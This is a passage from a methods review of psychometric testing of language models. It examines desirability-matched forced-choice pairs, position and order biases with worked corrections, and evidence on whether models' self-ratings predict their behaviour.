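when each trait has a variance of 1. In other words, about 45% of the variation between personas is in how desirable their profile is overall. A questionnaire that missed this part completely but captured everything else perfectly would still reach an average correlation of about $\sqrt{.55} = .74$, which counts as strong by the researchers' standard. Good recovery therefore doesn't show that the pairs can tell a generally desirable persona from a generally undesirable one.

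The pairs' smaller number of answers, a disadvantage that Okada and colleagues acknowledge, probably matters less. If 60 ratings recovered the traits with a correlation of .95, the standard formula for shortening a test predicts about .90 with half as many items. This estimate is rough because each choice between two statements carries information about two traits.

Researchers could test this directly with the existing data. For each persona, they could average the five assigned traits and, separately, the five estimated ones, reversing neuroticism in both, and then correlate the two averages across personas. A high correlation would mean that differences in loadings preserve the general level.

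### From personas to the model itself

The experiment shows that a model can make a persona look better on a rating scale when told to, but not that the model's ordinary self-description is exaggerated in the same way. A persona's answers can be compared with its assigned profile, but a model describing itself has no such profile.

People exaggerate more when researchers tell them to fake than when they apply for a job. On single-statement questionnaires, emotional stability scores shifted by 0.59 when people were told to fake and by 0.34 when they applied for a job. If models are similar, the shifts that Okada and colleagues found are larger than any exaggeration in a model's ordinary answers.

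Default profiles also differ from the one that the instruction to impress produces. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average scores for three models on the Big Five Inventory, beside human averages on the same 5-point scale:

| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
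| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5's self-descriptions are more favourable than people's on four traits, but about average on extraversion. When Okada and colleagues told GPT-5 to make its personas look good, extraversion rose along with the other traits. GPT-5's default answers therefore don't simply follow what people consider ideal.

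They may follow the ideal of a good assistant, who is careful and even-tempered but needn't be outgoing. That would be a problem for the matched pairs, because the desirability ratings were about "an adult person". For a person, "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" both scored 8.07. For an assistant, the first is clearly better. A model that presents itself as a good assistant could choose it every time, much as job applicants still exaggerate their conscientiousness.

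Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment without personas. Each model would describe itself three times: with no special instruction, when told to be honest, and when told to impress. The researchers should also collect ratings of what is desirable in an AI assistant and use them to match the pairs again. If telling a model to impress barely changed its self-ratings, its default answers would already be about as flattering as it can make them, though they could still be true.

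### When a good impression is accurate

A job applicant's flattering answer is a distortion because the applicant doesn't behave that well. But developers train models to be patient, careful and considerate. If the training succeeds, a model that describes itself this way is right, and a questionnaire that removes the desirable part of its answers removes accurate information about its traits.

Tests for socially desirable responding in people have the same difficulty. They contain statements that are too good to be true of most people, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", so someone who claims many such virtues is probably exaggerating. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports high scores on such a scale for populations simulated by GPT-4o, although a human sample in an earlier study scored even higher. High scores are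 suspicious for characters meant to resemble ordinary people, but the statement about mistakes could be nearly true of a chatbot describing itself.

There are also good reasons to distrust the favourable answers. A trait is supposed to hold across situations, but GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose by almost a full point just because the prompt contained more questions, so at least one of the two scores must be misleading. Training may also change what a model says about a sensitive subject more than it changes what the model does.

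Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, found evidence of this in how models judge people. They gave human participants and eleven models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families short descriptions of a person, such as a job applicant or a possible tenant, and asked for a rating. Each description combined several details, such as gender, nationality and work experience. This method reduces socially desirable answers in people because it makes the purpose of the study harder to guess.

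It didn't have this effect on the models. Models trained to follow instructions often rated members of marginalised groups more favourably when the description named the group. For example, when asked how close they could imagine being to someone, people gave lower ratings to people from mainly Muslim countries, while some models rated Syrians higher than Poles or Ukrainians. But negative biases remained in tasks where the subject was less explicit. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a marginalised group triggers an answer learned in training.

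A statement such as "I treat all people equally" makes its subject just as obvious. A model could learn to agree with it while still treating people differently when the prompt doesn't draw attention to the issue. Matched pairs wouldn't solve this, because they only show whether the model puts fairness above some other virtue. However, Weeber and colleagues tested relatively small open models on judgements of other people, so their evidence shows a risk for self-descriptions but doesn't measure it.

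The best format depends on what a researcher wants to know. Matched pairs are better for learning whether a model puts diligence above warmth, because a general tendency towards flattering answers largely cancels out. To learn whether one model is more considerate than another overall, researchers need ratings or another measure of the trait's absolute level, and they need to check the answers against behaviour. This check is easier with a model than with a job applicant, because researchers can show the model hundreds of its own mistakes and count how often it admits them.

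## Order effects in choices and in rating scales

Pairing two equally desirable statements makes the choice between them close, and trivial things can tip a close choice. One of them is the order in which the prompt presents the material. Order can affect a model's answer in four ways:

| What changes | Example | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The blunt statement comes first or second | Pairs, ranked blocks, scenarios, lists of rating options |
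| Label | The blunt statement is option A or option B | Any format with labelled options |
| Scale direction | 7 means "very accurate" or "very inaccurate" | Ratings and graded pairs |
| Item order | The statement about bluntness comes before or after one about kindness | Any questionnaire that runs in a single conversation |

The effects of position and label are hard to separate because most prompts print option A above option B. A model that always answers A may favour either the letter or the first position. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues removed the letters from multiple-choice questions. A measure of how unevenly the models treated the options fell from 5.5 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5, but only from 28.7 to 13.7 in Falcon-7B-Instruct. The letters therefore seem to explain most of GPT-3.5's bias and about half of Falcon's.

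Researchers first documented these effects in knowledge tests and opinion surveys. According to the same review, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options lowered models' performance by 13% to 75%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 43 models favoured option A in survey questions even when the order was random. Developers have since replaced those models, but some models from 2026 still have the problem.

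### What averaging over both orders does

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a model would choose statement X over statement Y 60% of the time if it had no position bias. The log-odds of choosing X would then be the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.40, or 0.41. If coming first adds 1 to a statement's log-odds, the log-odds of choosing X become 1.41 when X comes first and −0.59 when Y does. The model then chooses X 80% of the time in one order and 36% in the other, which averages to 58%, slightly below the unbiased 60%.

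| True preference for X | Bonus for first position | X first | X second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Averaging across orders recovers the direction of a preference but understates its strength, and the stronger the position bias, the greater the understatement. A researcher comparing two models with the same preferences could easily conclude that the one with more position bias has weaker preferences.

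Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages avoids this. In the first row, the average of 1.41 and −0.59 is 0.41, which converts back to 0.60. This method works only if the bonus is the same size in both orders, and it requires either the model's option probabilities or many repetitions of each order.

At temperature 0 the loss is greater. With a bonus of 1, the model picks the first statement in both orders whenever its true preference lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so every preference in that range comes out as a tie.

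*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias in models' economic choices was concentrated where the two options had similar utility. Matching the statements in a forced-choice questionnaire for desirability removes one of the main reasons for a clear preference, so the pairs that best resist flattering answers may also be the most exposed to position bias.

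### A neutral score from a model that always answers B

If a model always picks the first option, it chooses each statement only when that statement comes first. Each statement's average choice rate across both orders is then exactly 0.50, the same as for a model with no preference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows that this happens with real models.

They wrote 18 dilemmas that set two values against each other, such as candour and care. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. For each dilemma, the researchers took the share $p$ of answers in favour of one of the two values and calculated how far it was from an even split:

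$$\text{extremity} = \text{average over dilemmas of } 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

An extremity of 1 means that the model always chose the same value within each dilemma, and 0 means that it split its choices evenly in every dilemma. The researchers also counted cases of position lock, which are dilemmas where the model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders. The table shows five of the nine models.

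| Model | Extremity | Dilemmas with position lock |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered B 95% of the time, but its extremity alone would suggest that its preferences are almost evenly balanced. Claude Opus 4.8 appears to have weak preferences by the same measure, but its extremity was 0.62 in the seven dilemmas without position lock.

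Some locks occur by chance. A model with no preference and no bias would choose the same letter most often in both orders in about 34% of the dilemmas, or six of 18. Won and colleagues point out that Claude Sonnet 5's nine locks are therefore not clearly more than would occur by chance.

The bias also depends on how researchers access the model. The figures for the two Claude models come from Anthropic's command-line client. Opus 4.8 had 11 locks through that client, seven when Won and colleagues queried it directly through the API, and four when they also allowed it to reason before answering. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 18 locks to four once it could reason. However, Opus 4.8 reasoned on only 18% of the prompts, so reasoning may not explain its whole improvement.

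Newer models still have some locks. Claude Opus 5 had three when the dilemmas were in Korean and at most one when they were in English, although the reasoning settings differed too. Its extremity in Korean was 0.83, so few dilemmas can have been evenly split, and the three locks are probably not due to chance.

Misreading the replies can also produce a false lock. In one dilemma, 26 of the 40 replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 were refusals or hedges, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The researchers' first program counted a letter in these replies as a choice. Once they excluded such replies, the lock in that dilemma disappeared.

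### Thirty-two attributes in both orders

In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) treated display order as an experimental factor. Yazan told each model that a future update would improve one of two attributes and asked which one the model should choose. The 32 attributes, among them honesty, pride and clarity about one's own preferences, came from five questionnaires on how people see themselves. Four models each answered eight versions of the question for all 496 pairs in both orders, giving 31,744 answers.

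This task measures which traits a model chooses to improve, which is different from how it describes itself. A model could rank pride last because it treats pride as undesirable or because it treats its current level of pride as sufficient.

An attribute got a full point if it won in both orders, and both attributes got half a point if the winner changed with the order. An attribute's win rate is its share of the 31 points available against the other attributes. Position bias can therefore pull a win rate towards 50%, but it can't create a false winner.

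| Model | Position bias (0 = none, 1 = always the same place) | Pairs whose winner flips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.36 | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.45 | 46.2% |

A model that answered at random would flip on half of the pairs, so separating bias from noise takes both the flip rate and the bias index. The bias index is assumed here to be the difference between how often the model picks each position, which fits Yazan's description. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's flips then went to the same position, since subtracting those that went to the other only lowers 46.2% to 45%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, about 13% of pairs went to the favoured position and 6% to the other. Most of Claude Sonnet 5's flips therefore come from a systematic bias, while many of GPT-5.6 Terra's probably come from choices between closely matched options.

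The prompt always prints A above B, so these figures can't show whether the models favoured a position or a letter. Yazan also turned reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 5 had slightly fewer locks with reasoning on in Won and colleagues' dilemmas, so turning it on might reduce the model's flips here too.

The attributes at the top and bottom of the ranking stay there after the correction. In the basic version of the question, honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons on average over the four models, while pride won 9.7%. All eight attributes related to self-esteem finished in the lower half. Even for Claude Sonnet 5, where almost half of the pairs were ties, pride scored only 17.7%. That is 5.5 of 31 points, so pride must have lost to at least 20 of the other attributes in both orders.

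Scores near the middle are harder to interpret because they could come from many ties. In the basic version, Qwen's win rate for honesty was exactly 50%. It rose to 77.4% when choosing one attribute would reduce the other, and Yazan concludes that Qwen refuses to trade honesty away. But if the new wording made Qwen's answers depend less on position, honesty's score could rise without any change in preference. Counting how many of honesty's 31 pairs flipped under each wording would show whether this happened, and Yazan has published the data.

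Ties also weaken the evidence that the ranking is stable. Yazan compared each attribute's score in the basic version with its score after one change to the question, and only 26 of 384 comparisons showed a significant shift. But position decided so many pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen that real shifts would have been harder to detect.

### Flip rates in other choices

How often order matters varies greatly between tasks. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats several political science studies, reversing the pairs changed the winner in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. The researchers also sent 493 requests a second time without changing them, and only 1.4% of the winners changed, so most of the flips came from the order and not from random variation. Order had little effect on the final scores, which had a correlation of .982 between the two orders.

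The model chose the second statement slightly more often in one study and showed almost no preference for either position in the other. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from every later questionnaire.

Order mattered much more in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where models chose between two texts. Order decided between 8% and 84% of choices, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Choosing between long texts may differ from choosing between short self-descriptions, but with a range this wide, an average is a poor guide to the order effect for a particular model and task.

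*CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to a dilemma, each representing the values of a different region. The paper calls position bias negligible because a standard measure of association stayed below .10 for every region. However, the Eastern European response was listed first in 15.5% of the cases where models chose it, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread. The measure also pools all 17 models, so opposite biases can cancel out. The paper credits its balanced arrangement of the options with suppressing order effects, but balancing only spreads these effects evenly over the options and may leave each model just as sensitive to position.

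### Rating scales that run the other way

Rating scales have order effects too. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), Gupta and colleagues tested whether models' personality scores changed when they reversed the order of the answer options or the direction of the scale. They treated human scores as unaffected by such changes, so any difference would be evidence against using the same tests on models.

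*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed the answer options in a depression questionnaire with 21 questions, each with four options numbered from 0 to 3. Higher numbers normally mean more severe symptoms. In the reversed version, the options were renumbered in their new order, so higher numbers meant milder symptoms. After conversion to the same scale, the reversed version gave significantly lower depression scores for GPT-4o mini and a Llama model and slightly higher scores for a Qwen model.

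A preference for high numbers would produce the drop, because it would make a respondent look more depressed in the normal version and less depressed in the reversed one. A preference for the last option would do the same, since the highest number always came last.

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 120 Big Five items, with the five answer options in normal, reversed and shuffled order. The table shows the share of items that got the same answer in all three runs. The first column of figures is a baseline from three identical runs. All figures are for temperature 0.

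| Model | Identical prompts | Three option orders, items asked separately | Three option orders, single conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.7% | 11.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.2% | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 36.7% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 24.2% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.2% | 32.5% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92.5% | 54.2% | 66.7% |

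Most of these models looked almost perfectly reliable when given identical prompts, but changing the order of the options altered between 46% and 92% of the answers when each item stood alone. This measure is strict because it requires three identical answers, so even a move from "very accurate" to "moderately accurate" counts as a change. Still, the changes weren't trivial, since two runs differed by an average of 0.57 to 1.17 points per item on the 5-point scale, depending on the model. Trait scores may have changed less because they average over many items.

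All seven models are old, and the depression test also used older models. For models from 2026, there is less evidence on reversed scales than on reversed pairs.

### Earlier items in the same conversation

Agreement was higher for every model when all the items were in one conversation. Context may help a model settle on a stable self-description, or the model may be copying its earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues tested for copying by editing the conversation history so that the model appeared to have given the neutral answer to every previous item. Normally the models chose that answer for only two or three of the 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time.

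The order of the items mattered for the same two models. Sandhan and colleagues presented the items in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the five traits. The profiles of the two GPT models hardly changed, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, most of all when the items were grouped by trait. We would expect this pattern from copying, because an early answer would then influence the later answers on the same trait.

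A larger study seems to contradict the finding that conversation history makes answers more consistent. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected over two million answers from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. They found that reordering the questions alone could shift personality scores substantially, and that including the conversation history could make the scores more variable.

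The designs probably explain the difference. Sandhan and colleagues kept the items in the same order when they compared runs for consistency, so each run built up a similar history. If the order changes from run to run, so does the history, and copying earlier answers then makes the runs less consistent.

Tosato and colleagues also report that the standard deviation of scores on a 5-point scale was above 0.3 even within models with more than 400 billion parameters. On one of the scales in Contreras's study, the standard deviation across 25 models was 0.32. The questionnaires and models differ, but variation of this size within a single model could easily change its rank among other models.

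Asking each item in a fresh conversation removes this effect without additional prompts and prevents earlier answers from influencing any behavioural test that follows. But it doesn't make the answers more natural, since models may answer isolated items differently from a whole questionnaire, as Salecha and colleagues found.

### What the remedies cost

The remedies for position bias differ in how many prompts they require and in what they balance:

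| Remedy | Prompts per pair or block | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | Turns the bias into noise |
| Both orders of a pair | 2 | Balances the positions and reveals flips |
| Three rotations of a block of three | 3 | Puts each statement in each place once |
| All six orders of a block of three | 6 | Also balances which statement comes before which |
| Option probabilities | 1 per order | Replace repeated sampling, but not the second order |

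Random ordering is easy but can split a trait's statements unevenly between the two sides. If a trait has a statement in each of 12 pairs and a program orders each pair at random, at least eight of the trait's statements will be on the same side about 39% of the time. Placing exactly six on each side prevents this and takes no extra work. Meyer and colleagues found that this kind of balance was also missing from the choice tasks in which a preference for a label looked like a taste for risk.

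With blocks of three statements, rotation needs half as many prompts as using all six orders, but it doesn't balance which statement comes first in each pair. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB put every statement in every place once, yet A comes before B in two of the three. Using only ABC and CBA balances the order within each pair but leaves B in the middle both times. Li and colleagues used all six orders, which avoids both problems but takes 240 prompts for 40 blocks. For ten options, a full set would require more than 3.6 million prompts per item, so studies such as *CCD-Bench* vary the arrangement from item to item instead.

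Repeating a question in the same order doesn't correct order bias, because it only measures the biased answer more precisely. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repetition to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from .347 to .365. In a study by Brucks and Toubia that the same review describes, GPT-4 picked one position up to 92% of the time. Telling it that the order was random didn't remove the bias, but averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt did.

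*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents each pair of options in both orders and in four wordings, with random identifiers in place of fixed letters. This takes eight prompts per pair before any repetition, but it addresses the effects of position, label and wording together.

Rating scales can likewise be presented in both directions, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does with its questionnaires on values and the Big Five. This doubles the number of prompts. Reversing the scale on half of the items requires no extra prompts, but doesn't show which answers depend on the direction.

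Graded pairs need to be presented twice, with the left and right options swapped the second time. On the usual 7-point scale, a consistent model that answers 6 the first time should answer 2 after the swap. If it answers 3 instead, the two answers average 4.5, so the model leans towards the right by half a point, the distance from the midpoint of 4. Reversing the second answer to 5 and averaging it with the first gives a corrected preference of 5.5.

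Okada and colleagues had each persona answer each of the 30 pairs only once under each instruction, so no persona judged a pair in both orders under the same instruction. A bias toward one side that all personas share should do little harm, because the scoring model gives each pair a fixed left and right statement and its own thresholds, which can absorb the bias. A bias that differs between personas could still have lowered the match between estimated and assigned traits. Having each persona also answer the swapped pairs would show by how much, and give the forced-choice version the same 60 answers as the ratings.

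## Whether self-ratings predict behaviour

Balanced keying and balanced orders remove errors from a trait score, but the score may still be unrelated to the model's behaviour. Predictive validity is how well a trait score predicts behaviour that researchers measured separately. They usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 if ratings and behaviour are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Language models' self-ratings have mostly predicted behaviour poorly, though some of the tests had little chance of finding a link even if one existed.

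### What limits the correlation

Measurement noise in self-ratings or behaviour weakens the correlation between them, as it did between Brown's two formats. The observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the ratings were perfectly reliable and the behavioural measure had a reliability of .36, a true correlation of 1 would give an observed correlation of .60.

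Broad traits predict any single act only weakly, even in people, because they cover many kinds of behaviour. Conscientiousness, for example, includes tidiness, punctuality and ambition. In the human research that *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses as a benchmark, correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed .20, while the intention to do a specific thing correlates at about .47 with doing it. A correlation of .15 between a model's Big Five scores and its behaviour would therefore be roughly what we see in people.

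Few studies have enough models to detect such small correlations. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to .7. With 11 models, the interval runs from about −.3 to .8.

The correlation between self-ratings and behaviour can be calculated across several models or within one. A developer choosing the most cautious of several models needs the correlation across models, which shows whether models that rate themselves as more cautious also act more cautiously. Many researchers instead run one model many times under slightly different settings and test whether it acts more cautiously in the runs where it rates itself as more cautious. A habit of choosing high numbers distorts only the correlation across models, because it raises all of a model's ratings by about the same amount and so barely changes the differences between its runs.

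### Big Five scores and five behavioural measures

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 chat models, all now old, ranging from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals.

The researchers took five behavioural measures in separate conversations. For risk-taking, they counted how many of 32 cards a model turned over in a game where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. For social bias, they measured how strongly the model linked the names of social groups with positive or negative words. For honesty, they asked factual questions and measured both whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether its confidence stayed the same when it reviewed its answer. For sycophancy, they checked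 whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after reading that the user disagreed.

Big Five self-ratings varied 40% less in chat models than in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. But only about 24% of the links between a self-rated trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and just 52% of those went in the direction known from people. Chance alone would make about 5% of the links significant, so ratings and behaviour did seem to be connected in some cases, but in no consistent direction.

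Larger models did somewhat better. The share of links between self-ratings and behaviour that ran in the same direction as in humans was 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only the interval for Qwen3-235B excluded 50%, the share expected by chance. Even if the true share were 50% for all 12 models, at least one 95% interval would exclude 50% about 46% of the time, assuming the models are independent and the intervals accurate.

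A more basic weakness of this test is that Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, using 27 runs that differed only in system prompt, temperature and random seed. Stable self-ratings hardly vary between such runs, and what variation remains may be noise. Kocielnik and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later found that the variation in openness was noise. When they repeated the questionnaire under the same settings, the two sets of openness scores from each model had an average correlation of .01. Noise can't predict behaviour, so we can learn little from the results about whether a model that rates itself as more agreeable than other models is also more sycophantic.

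### Statements written for language models

Human questionnaires may simply ask about the wrong things. Contreras tested this by writing statements about what chatbots visibly do and comparing 25 models with one another. A factor analysis of the ratings sorted 100 of the 240 statements into five scales:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
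- Guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and being cautious
- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

For the behavioural test, Contreras wrote 20 casual user messages, four for each scale. One asks for restaurant recommendations in a way that invites an opinion without requiring one. Every model answered each message five times, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on five statements, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also rated all the replies, except those by models from their own developer.

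The table shows the correlations across the 25 models. The last column gives the highest correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings that is possible given the reliability of the two measures.

| Scale | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and model judges | People and model judges | Ceiling for the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .68 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .55 |
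| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .78 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .70 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .56 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

The mean correlation between models' self-ratings and people's ratings of them was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in people's ratings can't fully explain the low correlation, because the same ratings agreed much better with the model judges' ratings. Self-ratings failed most clearly for guardedness, which did not correlate positively with them even though it was the behaviour observers agreed about most. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

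Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is 71% of the ceiling, but the interval includes zero (−.18 to .70). Analysing each message separately supports a real but modest link, with a mean correlation of .22 and positive correlations for 13 of the 20 messages. Self-rated verbosity seems to be linked to unrequested additions rather than length, since it correlated at .35 with the number of offers of further help in the replies but only at .12 with the number of words.

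The 20 messages may have given the models too few opportunities to show some of these traits. For example, few people would notice excessive caution in a restaurant recommendation. When Contreras used only the four messages aimed at guardedness, the correlation for that trait rose from −.14 to .35. But the correlation for responsiveness fell to −.42 on its own four messages, where the people's ratings had a reliability of about zero. Four messages are too few to show whether this explanation is right.

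### Scales on which every answer counts the same way

The five scales have Cronbach's alphas of .93 to .97, which is excellent by the usual standard of internal consistency. But Meyer and colleagues found that a tendency to choose high or low numbers across items can produce values like these when all of a scale's items are keyed in the same direction.

At first sight, the questionnaire seems protected against this. On four of the scales, which have 81 items between them, Contreras had written 47 of the items as reverse-keyed. However, these keys refer to the 12 tendencies that Contreras started with, and the factor analysis then regrouped the items into new scales. The published scoring key shows what happened to their direction:

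| Scale | Items on which agreement raises the score | Items on which agreement lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0 | 29 |
| Deference | 0 | 26 |
| Guardedness | 16 | 0 |
| Boldness | 10 | 0 |

None of these scales is balanced. Contreras also advises treating the fifth, Verbosity, as a forward-only scale.

Some items contradict each other. Disagreeing with "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" raises the Responsiveness score, and so does disagreeing with "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". A model's Boldness score rises if it agrees that it states things plainly without qualification, and also if it agrees that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. A habit of agreeing or disagreeing would easily produce these combinations, but it's hard to see what trait would. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest Responsiveness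 score, 1.49, so its average answer to the 29 statements was 4.51 out of 5.

Correlations between the scales also suggest a lean towards agreement, which would lower Responsiveness and Deference and raise the other three. The three strongest correlations fit this pattern: −.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness, −.64 between Deference and Guardedness, and .43 between Responsiveness and Deference. The other seven are weak, so a single lean common to all statements can't be the whole explanation.

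Contreras considers acquiescence and reports that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items within a scale differ by at most 0.22 points. This comparison must use the original keys, because all the items in these four scales count in the same direction. It therefore can't reveal a lean that affects both groups of items equally.

Deference scores also vary little between models, which makes any correlation with behaviour hard to detect. All models scored between 1.01 and 1.98, so they agreed with nearly all of the deference statements. Many of these describe good practice, such as matching the length of a reply to the complexity of the question.

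If the lean is unrelated to behaviour, it pulls the correlations towards zero. Contreras's correction for noise doesn't help, because it corrects only for variation between runs, and a lean stays the same from run to run. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, the lean accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models. If the share is the same here, then with an average reliability of .44 for the people's ratings, even a perfect link between trait and behaviour would appear as a correlation of only .21 to .29. A true correlation of .5 would appear as .10 to .15, which is inside Contreras's interval.

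The true share is probably smaller, because Meyer and colleagues found less bias in proprietary models, and Contreras tested many of those. Still, the near-zero average may partly reflect the rating scale and not just a lack of self-knowledge. Contreras has published the data, so researchers could check this without running new models. They could use the original 240 statements to build scales with equal numbers of items in each direction, then compare the scores on these scales with the same 2,500 replies.

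### Agreement with model judges

The models' self-ratings on Responsiveness correlated at .53 with model judges' ratings but only at .18 with human ratings. Contreras warns that a researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the scale works.

The usual safeguards, adding more judges and checking whether they agree, wouldn't have caught the problem because they don't reveal a preference that all the judges share. The judges also don't seem to have rewarded obvious surface features, since self-ratings still correlated with their ratings at .67 after Contreras controlled for the replies' length, formatting and exclamation marks. Length did strongly affect the judges' verbosity ratings, which correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings.

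Contreras suggests that training may have given the judges and the other models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A simpler possibility is that more capable models both write replies that the judges prefer and agree less indiscriminately with questionnaire statements, which raises their Responsiveness score.

The difference between .53 and .18 is only just significant (p = .042) and would not be significant after correcting for the five scales tested. The judges also rated many more replies than the people did, so their averages contain less noise. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation with people's ratings to .26, which closes only a small part of the gap. The warning still seems sensible, because using one model's opinion to validate another's self-description assumes that the two don't share blind spots.

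### Advice in concrete dilemmas

Contreras's user messages were only loosely related to the individual questionnaire statements. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and two universities, instead uses a framework called STAR, which derives every scenario from a particular statement.

The researchers started with human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded 155 statements to describe how a chatbot advises people. For instance, a statement about putting oneself in another's shoes when upset became a recommendation that people do this. For each statement, they generated 16 scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions, one in line with the statement and one against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the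 2,262 that all three approved.

The 25 models were instructed to commit to one action and answered each scenario 20 times in their own words. Gemini 3 Flash then classified each reply by the action it recommended. The researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and agreed with all of them.

Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude that the models' self-reported values poorly predict their recommendations. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended the impulsive action. The statement and the scenario concern the same kind of advice, so a vague trait or a mismatch in subject cannot easily explain the discrepancy.

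However, a model can endorse a rule and break it in a dilemma without being inconsistent. The researchers kept only scenarios that posed a genuine dilemma, so each contains some reason to depart from the rule. Someone can sensibly believe in thinking before acting and still advise a friend to accept a good offer that expires tonight. The evidence that self-ratings fail to predict behaviour would be stronger if models that endorse caution more strongly recommended the impulsive action as often as other models do.

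That comparison between models is difficult here because the models gave similar advice, which left few differences for even accurate self-ratings to predict. Even where people split evenly between the two actions, the 20 replies from a single model mostly agreed more than 90% of the time, and single replies from ten different models agreed at least 83% of the time.

### Specific questions in the same conversation

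The self-ratings so far were all about general tendencies, so it's unclear whether the rating scale or the general questions were at fault. Kocielnik and colleagues kept the rating scale and changed the questions. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, with tasks much like those in the earlier study.

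Their questions follow psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior. In this theory, people's intentions guide what they do, and those intentions depend on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have. The questions therefore name a specific act in a specific situation. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the specific version is about the intention to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

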